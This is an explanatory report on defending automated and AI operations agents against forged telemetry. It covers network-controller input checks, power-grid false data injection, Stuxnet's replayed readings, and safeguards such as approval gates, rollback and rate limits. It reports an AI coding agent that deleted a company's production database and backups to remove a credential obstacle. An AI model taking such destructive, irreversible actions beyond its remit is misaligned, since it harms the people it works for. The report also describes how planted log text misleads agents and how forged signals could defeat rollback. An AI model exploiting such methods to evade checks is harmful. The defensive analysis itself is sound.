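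The failure spread too fast for people to approve each step. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which uses traffic data from internet providers, counts 32 locations that went offline. Half of them lost more than half their normal traffic within 14 minutes. When servers came back, waiting email programs overwhelmed them again. Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which the backlog keeps a system down after the original fault has gone. Traffic took almost 18 hours to begin recovering, and Microsoft put the full incident at 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to Redmond's *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026).

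More accurate health checks would not have prevented this, since the servers that failed the checks were not working. A limit on how much traffic the system could redirect might have helped. Some requests would have failed, but the remaining servers would have had less extra work.

### AI agents and failed repairs

As of early December 2026, no public post-mortem appears to describe an AI agent causing an outage by acting on a false health check. The year's best-known agent accident had a different cause. In April, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

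In *The 9-Second Post-Mortem*, Pignati writes that the agent had encountered mismatched credentials and tried to remove the obstacle, and he found no sign of prompt injection. The mismatch was apparently real, so the agent's mistake was its choice of remedy. The company's founder, lifeof_jer, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single request to the hosting provider deleted everything. A limit on the number of actions would not have helped.

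In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts a worse kind of accident, in which agents try to repair a complex fault and make it worse before anyone calls an engineer. The engineer would then have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, possibly while the agents were still making more. AWS's engineers had an easier task in one respect, because they knew what failover did and could disable it.

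At least one team at Amazon keeps its agent away from such repairs. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Amazon's own AI coding service. The agent considers whether an alarm is simply badly tuned, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read information. In one case it produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes and left the decision to the engineer on duty.

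## Checking signals against physical and network constraints

In some systems, physical laws or the system's structure limit which combinations of readings are possible, so a false reading can conflict with the others. Data that enters a network router must leave it, apart from small losses, and the power flowing into a junction of an electricity grid must equal the power flowing out. Software can use rules like these to catch a false reading even when nobody knows what caused it.

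### Wrong inputs to network controllers

A wide-area network connects a company's data centres across countries or continents. In many of these networks, a central program called the controller chooses traffic routes. It needs data on the demand (how much traffic has to travel between each pair of routers) and the topology (which links are working and how much they can carry).

*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied the post-mortems of every major outage in a large cloud provider's network from 2019 to 2024. Incorrect inputs to the controller were the most common cause and accounted for more than a third of the outages. In one case, newly updated software built its map of the network before all the routers had replied. The map left out about a third of the available capacity, so the controller held back traffic that the network could have carried. The controller worked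 correctly and found the best routes for the map it had.

The operators checked the inputs mainly for impossible values, such as an empty map or a region with no capacity. The faulty map passed because every region still had some capacity. Stricter fixed limits might have rejected an accurate map during a disaster that disabled many routers at once.

CrossCheck compares the controller's inputs with the routers' own measurements. These are the status of each link as seen from both ends, the number of bytes each end has sent or received, and the forwarding tables that determine where each router sends traffic. From the demand and the forwarding tables, CrossCheck calculates how much traffic each link should be carrying. It then relies on four rules, which the researchers tested on two weeks of data from the network:

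| Rule | How closely it held |
|---|---|
| Both ends of a link report the same status | In 99.98% of reports |
| Traffic sent into a link equals traffic received at the other end | Within 4% for 95% of links |
| Traffic entering a router equals traffic leaving it | Within 0.21% for 95% of routers |
| The load calculated from the demand equals the measured load | Within 5.6% for 75% of links and 15.3% for 95% |

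The last rule is the loosest, mainly because routes can change while the measurements are under way.

### How one false counter stands out

Suppose router X receives 100, 40 and 60 units of traffic over three links. It sends out 50 and 70 units over two other links and the rest to router Y, but its counter for the link to Y wrongly reads 30. (The numbers, apart from the false one, come from an example by Krentsel and colleagues.)

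X now appears to receive 200 units and send only 150. That gap is 25% of the incoming traffic, over a hundred times the usual discrepancy. It shows that one of X's counters is wrong but doesn't identify which one. Y's counter for the link from X reads 80, which matches the amount implied by X's other counters (200 − 50 − 70 = 80). If the two ends of every other link agree, X's counter for its link to Y is almost certainly the false one.

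If both ends of the link read 30, comparing them would not reveal the error. But CrossCheck also estimates the load from X's other links, from Y's other links and from the demand. All three estimates are 80, so CrossCheck chooses 80 by three votes to two. Krentsel and colleagues prove that CrossCheck always corrects false counters on a single link, as long as the demand, the routes and all the other counters are right apart from normal noise.

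Clusters of false counters are harder to correct because the estimates from neighbouring links may be wrong too. CrossCheck therefore first chooses a value for the link whose estimates agree most closely, then uses that value to help choose values for the others one by one.

Once CrossCheck has a load for every link, it compares these loads with the ones it calculated from the demand. A faulty counter usually causes mismatches on a few neighbouring links, while false demand figures cause them along every affected route. CrossCheck therefore raises an alarm only if mismatches are widespread, which in the network studied meant that fewer than 71.4% of links matched to within about 5.6%. To check the topology, it takes a majority vote of five signals for each link: two status reports from each end and whether the link is carrying traffic.

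### What CrossCheck caught and missed

Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck for four weeks on live data, without letting it affect the network. It raised no false alarms and caught the only known incident, in which a software bug doubled every demand figure in a copy of the database. The error lasted for most of three days before staff noticed it.

The researchers also simulated faults using data from the same network, because one incident is not enough to estimate a detection rate. When they removed 2% to 3% of total demand, CrossCheck detected the change 74% of the time, and when they removed 5% or more, it always did. It raised no false alarms even when they replaced up to 30% of the counters with zeros, but false alarms started once more than 4% of routers reported no forwarding tables.

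CrossCheck is less reliable on small networks, where an increase in one demand figure can cancel a decrease in another on the same link. It can also miss errors that affect few links. With the settings above, about 250 links in a network of 1,000 would fail to match on a normal day, and an alarm would require about 286, so a false figure that affected only one five-link route would probably pass.

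These gaps matter more if someone is trying to deceive the system. The simulations changed figures at random to imitate bugs, whereas an adversary could keep the changes small or falsify several counters so that they agree. Someone who controlled a router could also alter its link status, byte counts and forwarding table together. No bug in the five years of outages had affected even two of these at once, but this is weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

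### Bad-data detection in power grids

Power companies have compared readings in a similar way for decades. A grid's control centre collects readings from meters and uses them to estimate the condition of the whole grid. Engineers often use a simplified model, in which the readings depend on the grid's state as follows:

z = Hx + e

- **z** is the list of m meter readings, such as the power flowing along each line.
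- **x** is the grid's state, a list of n unknown quantities. In this model they are voltage angles, which describe the timing of the alternating voltage at each junction.
- **H** is a table of numbers with m rows and n columns, which converts any state into the readings it should produce. It depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties.
- **e** is the noise, a list of the small random errors in the readings.

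A grid normally has more readings than unknowns, so the readings partly duplicate one another and software can check whether they agree. The control centre first calculates x̂, the state that best fits the readings. The standard formula is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped, ⁻¹ denotes a matrix inverse, and W is a table that gives more weight to accurate meters. (Each meter's weight is 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of its error.)

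Hx̂ is then the list of readings that the estimated state would produce, and the residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and that list. The control centre raises an alarm if ‖z − Hx̂‖, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, exceeds a threshold τ.

Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same power flow and read 50, 50 and 56 megawatts. The best estimate is the average, 52, and the differences are −2, −2 and 4. Their combined size is √(4 + 4 + 16), or about 4.9, so a threshold of 3 would trigger an alarm. The third meter has the largest difference, so the control centre can discard its reading and repeat the calculation. Readings of 50, 51 and 49 would give a combined size of about 1.4 and no alarm.

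A lower threshold misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the residual is in units of the expected noise, the squared residual follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Engineers can use that distribution to choose a threshold that noise alone will exceed, say, 1% of the time.

### False readings that fit the model

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that coordinated false readings can pass the residual test. They pass if the changes to the readings match what the model predicts for a change in the grid's state. The estimate then moves to a false state while the residual stays exactly the same, so lowering the threshold does not help distinguish the false readings from the true ones.

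Engineers' existing methods for handling several related errors at once used the same residual test to check whether anything was wrong, although they had seemed suitable for deliberate attacks too.

Such an attack is difficult in practice because the attacker has to know the grid's current configuration, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures, and alter readings from meters that are often inside protected substations. But the attacker may need to control only a few meters. In an extended version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated a grid with 300 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect) and 1,122 meters. Giving one state variable a chosen false value usually required controlling only ten meters.

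The proof applies to the simplified model, which is less accurate for large grids. The harm would also depend on how the control centre used the false estimate. People usually take part in the centre's decisions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experienced operators might notice something odd.

### Protecting meters and changing the grid

One defense was to secure some of the meters. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of "basic" measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Such a set has just enough measurements to determine the grid's whole state. If nobody can falsify those readings, a false state will conflict with at least one of them, although noise could still mask a very small error.

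The 300-bus grid has roughly 300 state variables, so about 300 of its 1,122 meters would need protection. Operators can also install instruments that measure selected state variables directly. Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018) warn in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* that these upgrades can be expensive and that some existing equipment will stay in service for decades.

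Lakshminarayana and Yau instead studied moving-target defences, which make the attacker's knowledge out of date. Some power lines have devices that can change the lines' reactance, which affects how power divides among them. Changing the reactance changes H, so false readings that fitted the old model may not fit the new one.

An attacker who can still see the meter readings can eventually learn the new model. Lakshminarayana and Yau cite earlier work in which this took 500 to 1,000 sets of readings for a 14-bus grid. At one set every five to ten seconds, that would take about 40 minutes to three hours, so the operator might need to change the settings roughly every hour.

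Random changes are not enough, because some attacks designed for the old settings also fit the new ones. Lakshminarayana and Yau derive conditions under which no old attack fits the new settings, but the devices may not have enough range to meet those conditions. Larger changes generally expose more attacks but also cost more. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) explains that operators normally choose the reactances that make generation cheapest, so changing them raises the cost. Lakshminarayana and Yau compare this added cost to an insurance premium, which the operator pays whether or not anyone attacks.

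The defence can become predictable. According to Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, most existing methods choose a single plan for each set of operating conditions, so similar conditions produce similar settings, which an attacker can learn. Xiao and Weng trained a generative AI model to propose many plans for the same conditions. In simulations of grids with 118 and 300 buses, it produced plans about ten times faster than existing methods and balanced security and cost better. Having several plans to choose from also helps when some of the devices are busy controlling power flows, which is their main job.

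### Stuxnet's replayed readings

Genuine readings from an earlier time can also fit a model perfectly. An early version of Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, used such readings to hide an attack on the plant's centrifuges. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it raised the gas pressure. The plant's control program, alarm software and operators would have received normal readings that called for no action. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, also reports the recording, which consisted of 21 snapshots taken one second apart. Whether the attack caused any damage is unknown. Many accounts wrongly attribute the replay to Stuxnet's better-known later attack, which changed the centrifuges' speed. Comparing the replayed readings from different sensors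 would probably not have exposed them, because they were genuine and had been recorded together. Software might have detected the same random noise repeating every 21 seconds, and a pressure gauge outside the malware's control could have shown the real pressure.

### How far cross-checking works for IT telemetry

An online service's logs, metrics and traces record many of the same events, so software can check them against each other. If a server fails its health check while the load balancer records it answering 80 requests a second, the health check is probably wrong. If a shop's log suddenly fills with payment errors but the payment company's records show nothing unusual, someone should investigate before the software rolls anything back.

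However, no conservation law connects these signals. One page view may cause fifty database queries, or none if the server has a stored copy of the page. Many systems keep traces for only a sample of requests, and an overloaded server may lose log lines. Software can estimate the usual ratios from past data, but a new release may change them suddenly. The comparison therefore needs wide tolerances, which let a forger alter signals more without being detected.

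The strictest checks in IT usually involve network traffic. For example, hosting companies could have checked the 2024 complaints about Tor relays against their own traffic records. Krentsel and colleagues expect their approach to work for other control systems, but their examples (network monitoring, building climate control and power management) involve network or physical quantities, not the text of log entries.

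As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how well comparing logs, metrics and traces detects forged telemetry. Bilal and colleagues list compromised operational evidence as a threat to AI agents and recommend independent checks before an agent acts.

#### True events with false explanations

Cross-checking can show that an event happened without showing what caused it. In the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the error counts would have agreed with the logs, but they could not have shown that the planted explanation was false. Someone who floods a network with unwanted traffic raises both the demand and the routers' counters, and CrossCheck would correctly find that they match.

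An agent can sometimes test an explanation directly. If a log entry blames failed connections on an outdated server, the agent can check whether other visitors are still connecting to it successfully. If they are, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete. Such tests are most useful when the agent needs to read text written by outsiders and a defence like AIOpsShield can't remove it.

A missing record is weaker evidence of forgery than a contradictory one. The invented errors Tenet sent to Sentry would have had no matching entry in the website's server logs. But a real error in a visitor's browser may not leave one either, so software that rejected every unmatched report would also discard reports of real bugs.

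#### Sources with a common origin

Two sources confirm each other only if their errors are independent. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong 0.01% of the time. If one copies the other, both will be wrong 1% of the time, so the second source adds nothing.

Telemetry signals can share an origin that is easy to overlook. Some monitoring tools calculate metrics by counting log lines, so a forged line changes both the log and the metric. A single program may also collect a server's logs, metrics and traces, and an intruder who controls that server can falsify all three. Sentry's AI and Cursor agreed on a harmful repair because their information had a common origin.

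CrossCheck reduces this risk by using signals from different parts of each router, most of which play no role in producing the controller's inputs. It also runs separately from the controller, with its own database, so one bug is less likely to affect both. An operations team could do something similar by testing its website from an outside network, using an account with no access to the servers. An intruder on one of the servers could not directly change the test results, but might recognise the test requests and answer them normally.

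The team also has to decide what the software does when sources disagree. If it acts only when all of them agree, an adversary can prevent a necessary repair by forging one. Following the majority makes this harder, unless several sources depend on the same underlying source and the adversary can forge that. CrossCheck instead alerts the operators and leaves the decision to them, which is practical only if they have time to respond.

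## Limits on what automated systems may do

Filters and cross-checks are meant to keep a system from accepting forged signals. Other safeguards limit the harm when it accepts one anyway. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that operators should plan for successful attacks as a normal part of running AI applications.

### Why a good filter still lets attacks through

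Suppose a filter stops 90% of forged signals and an adversary sends 20. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, the filter stops all 20 with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 88%.

| Share of attempts the filter stops | Chance that at least one of 20 gets through | Chance that at least one of 100 gets through |
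|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. An adversary who sends the same text 20 times may get the same result each time, in which case the 88% is too high. One who rewrites the text after each failure may succeed more often than the table shows. The calculation also leaves out any response to the failed attempts. A defender could block the sender after the first few, but the sender may be able to switch to a new address or account.

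### Least privilege

Under least privilege, each program has only the permissions its task requires. If an agent's account can only read logs and restart one web service, no log entry can make it change the company's domain records. The platform enforces this limit, so it holds even when the model has been completely misled.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026) describes a pilot in which an agent configured a computer network shared by several customers. Interfaces that let the agent make higher-level requests made it more reliable but did not change how often it damaged other customers' networks. The separation between customers in the network itself limited the damage. The pilot had only 4 to 20 runs for each combination of interface and task, so it is weak evidence about how often such damage occurs.

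Microsoft advises customers to start by giving its Azure SRE Agent access to a single resource, such as one web application. It recommends access to a group of related resources for production work and to a whole subscription only for development and testing.

Someone has to work out which permissions each repair needs, and an unexpected fault may require a permission the agent lacks. If staff add permissions after each repair that fails for this reason and never remove any, the agent gradually gains broad access.

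Least privilege also can't prevent an agent from misusing the permissions it has. An agent allowed to install a new version of a program can usually install an old, vulnerable one too. As the Cline incident showed, an agent with narrow permissions can sometimes reach a more powerful system through a resource they share.

### Separate identities for investigating, proposing and approving

An organisation can give these three jobs to different accounts, so that someone who takes over the investigating agent still can't carry out a repair. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes such a design for restarting parts of a large application. A diagnosis agent has read-only access, and a planner agent proposes a repair. Ordinary software checks the proposal against fixed rules, and a verifier agent then approves or rejects it.

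The approver can also be a person. In an example from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, the Azure agent drafts a repair plan but can't execute it until a manager with the Administrator role approves it.

Separation of duties adds delay and more accounts to manage. It protects better against a compromised account than against false information, because three agents that read the same forged log entry can all reach the same wrong conclusion. The approver therefore needs an independent source of information.

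Bilal and colleagues define each level of autonomy by the tools an agent can use to read, the tools it can use to make changes, and the checks it can't bypass. They separate the authority to propose a change from the authority to execute it. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less for agents that make changes.

### A fixed list of permitted actions

The planner in *Rebooting Microreboot* can choose from only seven types of action. It has no way to express any other, so the design does not depend on its honesty or good judgement. If a proposal breaks a rule, the checking software rejects it and reports which rule it broke. The planner may try up to three times.

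AWS limits its DevOps Agent, which it now calls Ops Agent, to a list of permitted operations. Microsoft's agent can instead run any Azure command that its permissions cover, except deletions and commands for Key Vault, where customers store passwords and keys. It also can't modify a resource that someone has locked as read-only. Microsoft gives assigning access rights as an example of a command the agent can run, although the agent's account would need permission to assign them.

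A list of permitted operations is safer than a list of blocked ones when the cloud provider adds a new command, since the agent can't use the command until someone adds it to the list. A list of blocked operations would stop the new command only if whoever wrote the list had anticipated it.

The safer approach also prevents some useful repairs. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026) describes two tests of an AWS agent. In the first, Takayama deleted a firewall rule so that an application could no longer reach its database. The agent correctly proposed restoring the rule but could not do so because that operation was not on the list. In the second, a network route was missing, and the agent restored it after Takayama approved the change.

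Limiting a system to a list of permitted actions does not prevent it from choosing a harmful one. Almost any sensible list includes restarting a service, but an adversary who can trigger restarts all day can keep the service from working. Tighter rules can help by restricting the details of an action as well as its type. For example, an agent might be allowed to roll a program back only to versions with no known security flaws.

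### Approval settings in Azure and AWS

An approval gate stops an action until a person or a separate system agrees to it. The Azure and AWS agents both have one, with different defaults.

| Setting | Azure SRE Agent | AWS Ops Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access at the start | Read-only | Read-only, apart from opening tickets |
| Approval for changes to cloud resources | Depends on the mode | Always required |
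| Default for automatic incident response | Acts without approval, if it has permission | Proposes a change and waits |
| Permissions during a change | Those of the agent's account, or an administrator's for that operation | Only those for the approved operation and resources |
| Refused even with approval | Deletions, Key Vault commands, changes to read-only resources | Deletions, changes to limits on permissions, operations that pass a role to another service |

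In October 2025, Microsoft announced that by default its agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. As of June 2026, a new agent starts in Review mode, in which it asks before making changes. But response plans, which customers write to determine how the agent handles particular incidents, default to Autonomous, as do scheduled tasks.

An agent with read-only access can't make changes on its own, even in Autonomous mode. It needs an administrator to authorise the operation, and Microsoft says it does not keep the administrator's permissions afterwards. The risk arises when a customer grants the agent permanent write access and leaves a response plan on its default, Autonomous mode. A forged alert could then start a repair that nobody reviews. Microsoft recommends the more cautious Review mode for production incidents and security alerts.

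In Review mode, the agent shows Approve and Deny buttons only for operations on Azure infrastructure. Unless the customer adds separate controls, it can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without asking. A false diagnosis could therefore reach colleagues or another agent before anyone has approved it.

In mid-2026, AWS listed a simpler safeguard against prompt injection: the agent could not change customers' systems, apart from opening tickets and support cases. The agent can now make changes that an operator approves, a feature that AWS's *Document history* dates to 25 August. Customers have to switch the feature on and create a role for it.

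That role can be very broad. The standard policy, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), grants elevated permissions for changes an operator has approved, and Takayama found that it covers nearly everything except identity and credential services. But the role sets only the upper limit. For each approved change, the agent receives temporary credentials that work only for that operation on the resources it involves. If someone approves a new network route, the agent can't use the same credentials to alter a database.

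According to AWS's *Agent guardrail control*, the company's cost-analysis product, FinOps Agent, can create tickets without approval in scheduled or event-driven tasks because the customer authorised this when setting up the task. Other agents treat tickets as signals, so a false ticket could start an investigation elsewhere.

AWS also makes customers responsible for ensuring that the data sources they connect contain trusted data. This is nearly impossible for ordinary web logs, because visitors write parts of them.

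### Arguments for and against human approval

Without human approval, one false alert at night could lead to a series of harmful changes before staff arrive. A person may also know things that aren't in the logs, such as that a colleague is testing the system that afternoon. Diagnosis is another reason to keep people involved. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes AI as excellent at reading logs but still prone to mistake correlation for cause. Attackers can exploit that weakness by planting false diagnoses in telemetry.

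Reviewers get tired, though, and most requests they see are routine. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, reports that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts from prescribing software. Many overrides were reasonable because the alerts did not matter for the patient. But a clinician who dismisses irrelevant alerts all day may also dismiss an important one. Similarly, an engineer who approves dozens of sensible restarts could approve a bad one, although the clinical figures can't show how often.

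Reviewers may also see only the agent's account of the problem. In Microsoft's sample request, the agent blames high memory use in one sentence, proposes a restart and warns of brief downtime. An engineer could approve or reject it in seconds, but only by trusting the diagnosis. A request to return a program to an older version because the new one fails could look equally ordinary.

A better approval request would show the original measurements, mark any text that an outsider could have written, and include a result from an independent source. AWS keeps a journal of its agent's reasoning and actions, which the agent can't alter. The journal helps a reviewer see how the agent reached a conclusion, but if the agent relied on a false log entry, the journal would record that entry as the reason.

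Microsoft suggests that customers use Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch the repairs they consistently approve to Autonomous. This leaves fewer requests to review, which should help reviewers concentrate on the rest. But a month of good decisions on ordinary faults is weak evidence of good decisions under attack, and an adversary would try to imitate the faults whose repairs no longer need approval.

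Delay is the most serious objection to requiring human approval in security work. An intruder can copy data or spread to other computers while a request is pending. Even for ordinary faults, someone must be awake to approve a repair, and in Microsoft's example the alert arrives at 3:47 a.m.

One compromise is to let software take a limited, reversible step immediately but require a person's approval before it goes further. For example, it could disconnect an employee's laptop for 30 minutes, then reconnect it unless an analyst extends the block. *When Should a DevOps Agent Act Without Human Approval* describes a similar level of autonomy, in which the agent acts, notifies staff and gives them a set time to override it. The article recommends this only for a narrow class of actions. Disconnecting a hospital's patient-record system, even for 30 minutes, would not belong in that class.

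### Trial runs

The simplest trial is a dry run, in which software checks a command without applying it. This catches commands that are badly formed or that the system would refuse, but it can't show whether the repair is a good idea.

A staged change tests a repair on a few machines first. Suppose an agent is about to replace a program on 1,000 servers because errors have risen. It could start with ten, wait half an hour, compare them with the other 990, and stop if the ten got worse.

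Comparing changed servers with unchanged ones helps against forged signals because it can expose a repair that does nothing. An adversary who caused the errors with bad requests can stop sending them when the repair begins, making the repair seem to have worked. But errors would then decrease on the unchanged servers too. To avoid this, the adversary would have to know which servers had changed and send different traffic to each group.

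Staged changes take time and need several similar machines. They reveal only problems that someone measures. A server with an old security flaw may answer every customer correctly, so it would pass a trial that measures only errors and speed.

On 2 December 2026, AWS added documentation for running its agent's repair plans one stage at a time, with options to stop a plan and roll back its changes.

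### Undoing an agent's changes

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built STRATUS, a system of AI agents that repairs cloud applications without human approval and reverses repairs that make matters worse. One agent detects faults and another diagnoses them, but neither may change anything. A third carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes them.

The repair agent groups its commands into transactions, each of which the system either keeps or undoes as a whole. A transaction may contain at most 20 commands. The agent records the system's state before it starts. Afterwards it calculates how serious the remaining problems are with the formula

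μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service guarantees and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that set how much each kind of problem counts. A total crash counts as infinitely serious. If μ is no higher than before, the repair stands. If it is higher, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no completed transaction leaves μ above its value when the fault was first detected. This property, which they call transactional no-regression, holds because reading changes nothing, a repair that is kept can't have raised μ, and undoing a repair returns the system to its earlier state. It requires that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undoing restores the earlier state exactly.

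The guarantee does not cover what happens during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, an agent stops a service with μ at 15, installs a faulty version and restarts it. μ rises to 24 and then 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15, and customers would still have experienced the worse service in the meantime.

#### Results

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, the benchmark that Pasquini and colleagues used for their attacks. All the results below are for GPT-4o.

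| System | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, with undo and retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Best of the other agents | 6 of 13 (46.2%) | 223 seconds |

The first repair usually failed, and trying again from the damaged state rarely helped. Retries worked much better when STRATUS first undid the failed attempt. With only 13 problems the percentages are imprecise, but nine against three is a large gap. STRATUS cost an average of $0.88 per problem, compared with $0.16 when it made only one attempt and $0.21 for the best of the other agents.

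STRATUS solved 50.0% of 18 problems from a second benchmark, ITBench, while the benchmark's own agent solved 9.2%. This result is less convincing because, in eight of the problems, STRATUS took advantage of artificial faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected parts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

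*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, treats the STRATUS guarantee as a form of rollback. It notes that the evidence for this and similar agent safeguards comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

#### Why a forged signal can defeat rollback

The experiments used faults, not adversaries, and STRATUS uses telemetry to decide whether to undo a repair. Suppose STRATUS acted on a false diagnosis and installed an older, vulnerable version of a web server. If the adversary then stopped sending bad requests, the alerts would clear, μ would fall, and STRATUS would keep the vulnerable version. Its final checks would also pass, because they test whether the alert has cleared, customers' requests succeed and the components are healthy.

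An adversary could also make STRATUS undo a good repair by causing new alerts just before it calculates μ. Measuring μ from sources that outsiders can't influence would make both attacks harder. Adding a count of known security flaws to the formula would help with the first attack.

#### Actions that no rollback can reverse

STRATUS allows only actions that it has a way to undo. It replaces some destructive actions with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Antivirus quarantine works on the same principle. The copies take up space, and the restriction makes a few repairs impossible.

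Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is unrealistic for some changes, including those that involve outside systems. Disclosing a secret is the clearest case. If an agent posts a database password where an adversary can read it, staff can replace the password but can't take back customer records the adversary has already copied. Nor can they recall an email once someone has read it. If an agent briefly points a company's domain records at an attacker, restoring the records does not recover messages that went to the attacker in the meantime. Removing a hostile program does not reverse what it did while it ran.

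Reading can be as irreversible as writing. STRATUS classes read-only commands as harmless because they do not change the system. That holds for reading an error count, but a system that reads a password can leak it by repeating it in a report. Microsoft's ban on Key Vault commands addresses this risk.

### Rate limits on actions

A rate limit caps how much automation can change within a given time, regardless of what triggered the changes. Suppose the limit is 2% of 1,000 servers, or 20 servers, in any 60-minute period. If staff notice an error after three hours and stop the automation immediately, it will have changed at most 3 × 20 = 60 servers.

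This assumes that the limit covers all automated changes together, that each change affects one server, and that a badly changed server does not harm the others. The total also depends on how the software measures an hour. If the allowance resets on the clock hour, an error lasting from 9:59 to 12:59 falls in four clock hours and could affect 80 servers.

A three-hour delay is plausible. In Amazon's outage of October 2025, engineers switched off the harmful failover about four hours after connection errors began. Amazon has since promised to cap how much capacity failover can remove.

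Kubernetes has a more refined limit, which depends on how many machines seem to have failed. When machines stop responding, it normally moves work off at most one machine every ten seconds. If at least 55% of the machines in a zone seem unhealthy, it slows to one every 100 seconds, or stops entirely in clusters of 50 machines or fewer. If every machine in every zone appears to have failed, it moves nothing, because it assumes the problem is its own connection to them. The limit becomes stricter as the reports become less plausible, which an operator would also want if the reports were forged.

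The limit delays large, urgent changes. At 20 servers an hour, installing a critical security update on all 1,000 would take 50 hours. Staff can raise the limit, but a convincing false warning could then lead them to raise it for the wrong update. An adversary could also trigger harmless restarts until the hourly allowance is gone, delaying a necessary repair. Reserving part of the allowance for changes that a person requests would reduce this problem.

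A rate limit does little when one action can cause serious harm. The agent that destroyed PocketOS's data needed only one request, and an agent can redirect a company's email by changing one record. A rate limit also can't help when a forged signal makes the system do nothing. Operators need to weigh actions by their possible effects, so that changing a shared database counts for far more than restarting one of 1,000 servers.

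### A manual stop

Every rate limit relies on someone eventually stopping the automation. A manual stop works even if nobody yet knows which signal is false. Amazon's engineers used one when they disabled failover.

Stopping an agent should not depend on its cooperation. AWS lets people send messages to a running investigation, but the agent reads them between steps of its reasoning. Revoking the agent's credentials is more reliable, because the platform then refuses its next command whether or not it has read the message. The people on duty need the authority to revoke credentials and a way to do it that works during an outage.

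Stopping an automated system can leave a repair half finished, for example with a service switched off for an update that never arrives. It also disables useful automation, so staff must be ready to take over the work. An adversary might even want the system stopped. If forged alerts made security software disconnect one computer after another, staff might switch the software off, and a real intruder would then face no automatic response. Stopping only one type of action leaves more of the defence running.

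### Official guidance

Government guidance generally accepts automated response but not as a replacement for people. In May 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published joint guidance with other countries on SIEM and SOAR systems. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software carries out prepared responses to alerts. The guidance warns that SOAR can't replace human incident responders. It also says that a central difficulty is making the software act on real incidents without disrupting normal activity or getting in the responders' way.

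The US standards agency NIST revised its incident-response guide, Special Publication 800-61, in April 2025. Revision 3 follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, whose examples of containment include automatic action by security software and manual action by responders. It leaves the choice to each organisation.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and deciding in advance which steps require human approval. It also warns that people tend to trust an automated system too much once it has worked reliably for a while. This is a risk in moving repairs from Review to Autonomous after a few good weeks.

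All three documents are advice, although a contract or a regulator can require an organisation to follow such advice. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and its obligations take effect in stages. It requires that people be able to override or stop any system it classes as high-risk. These systems include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, but an agent that restarts an online shop's servers probably would not qualify.
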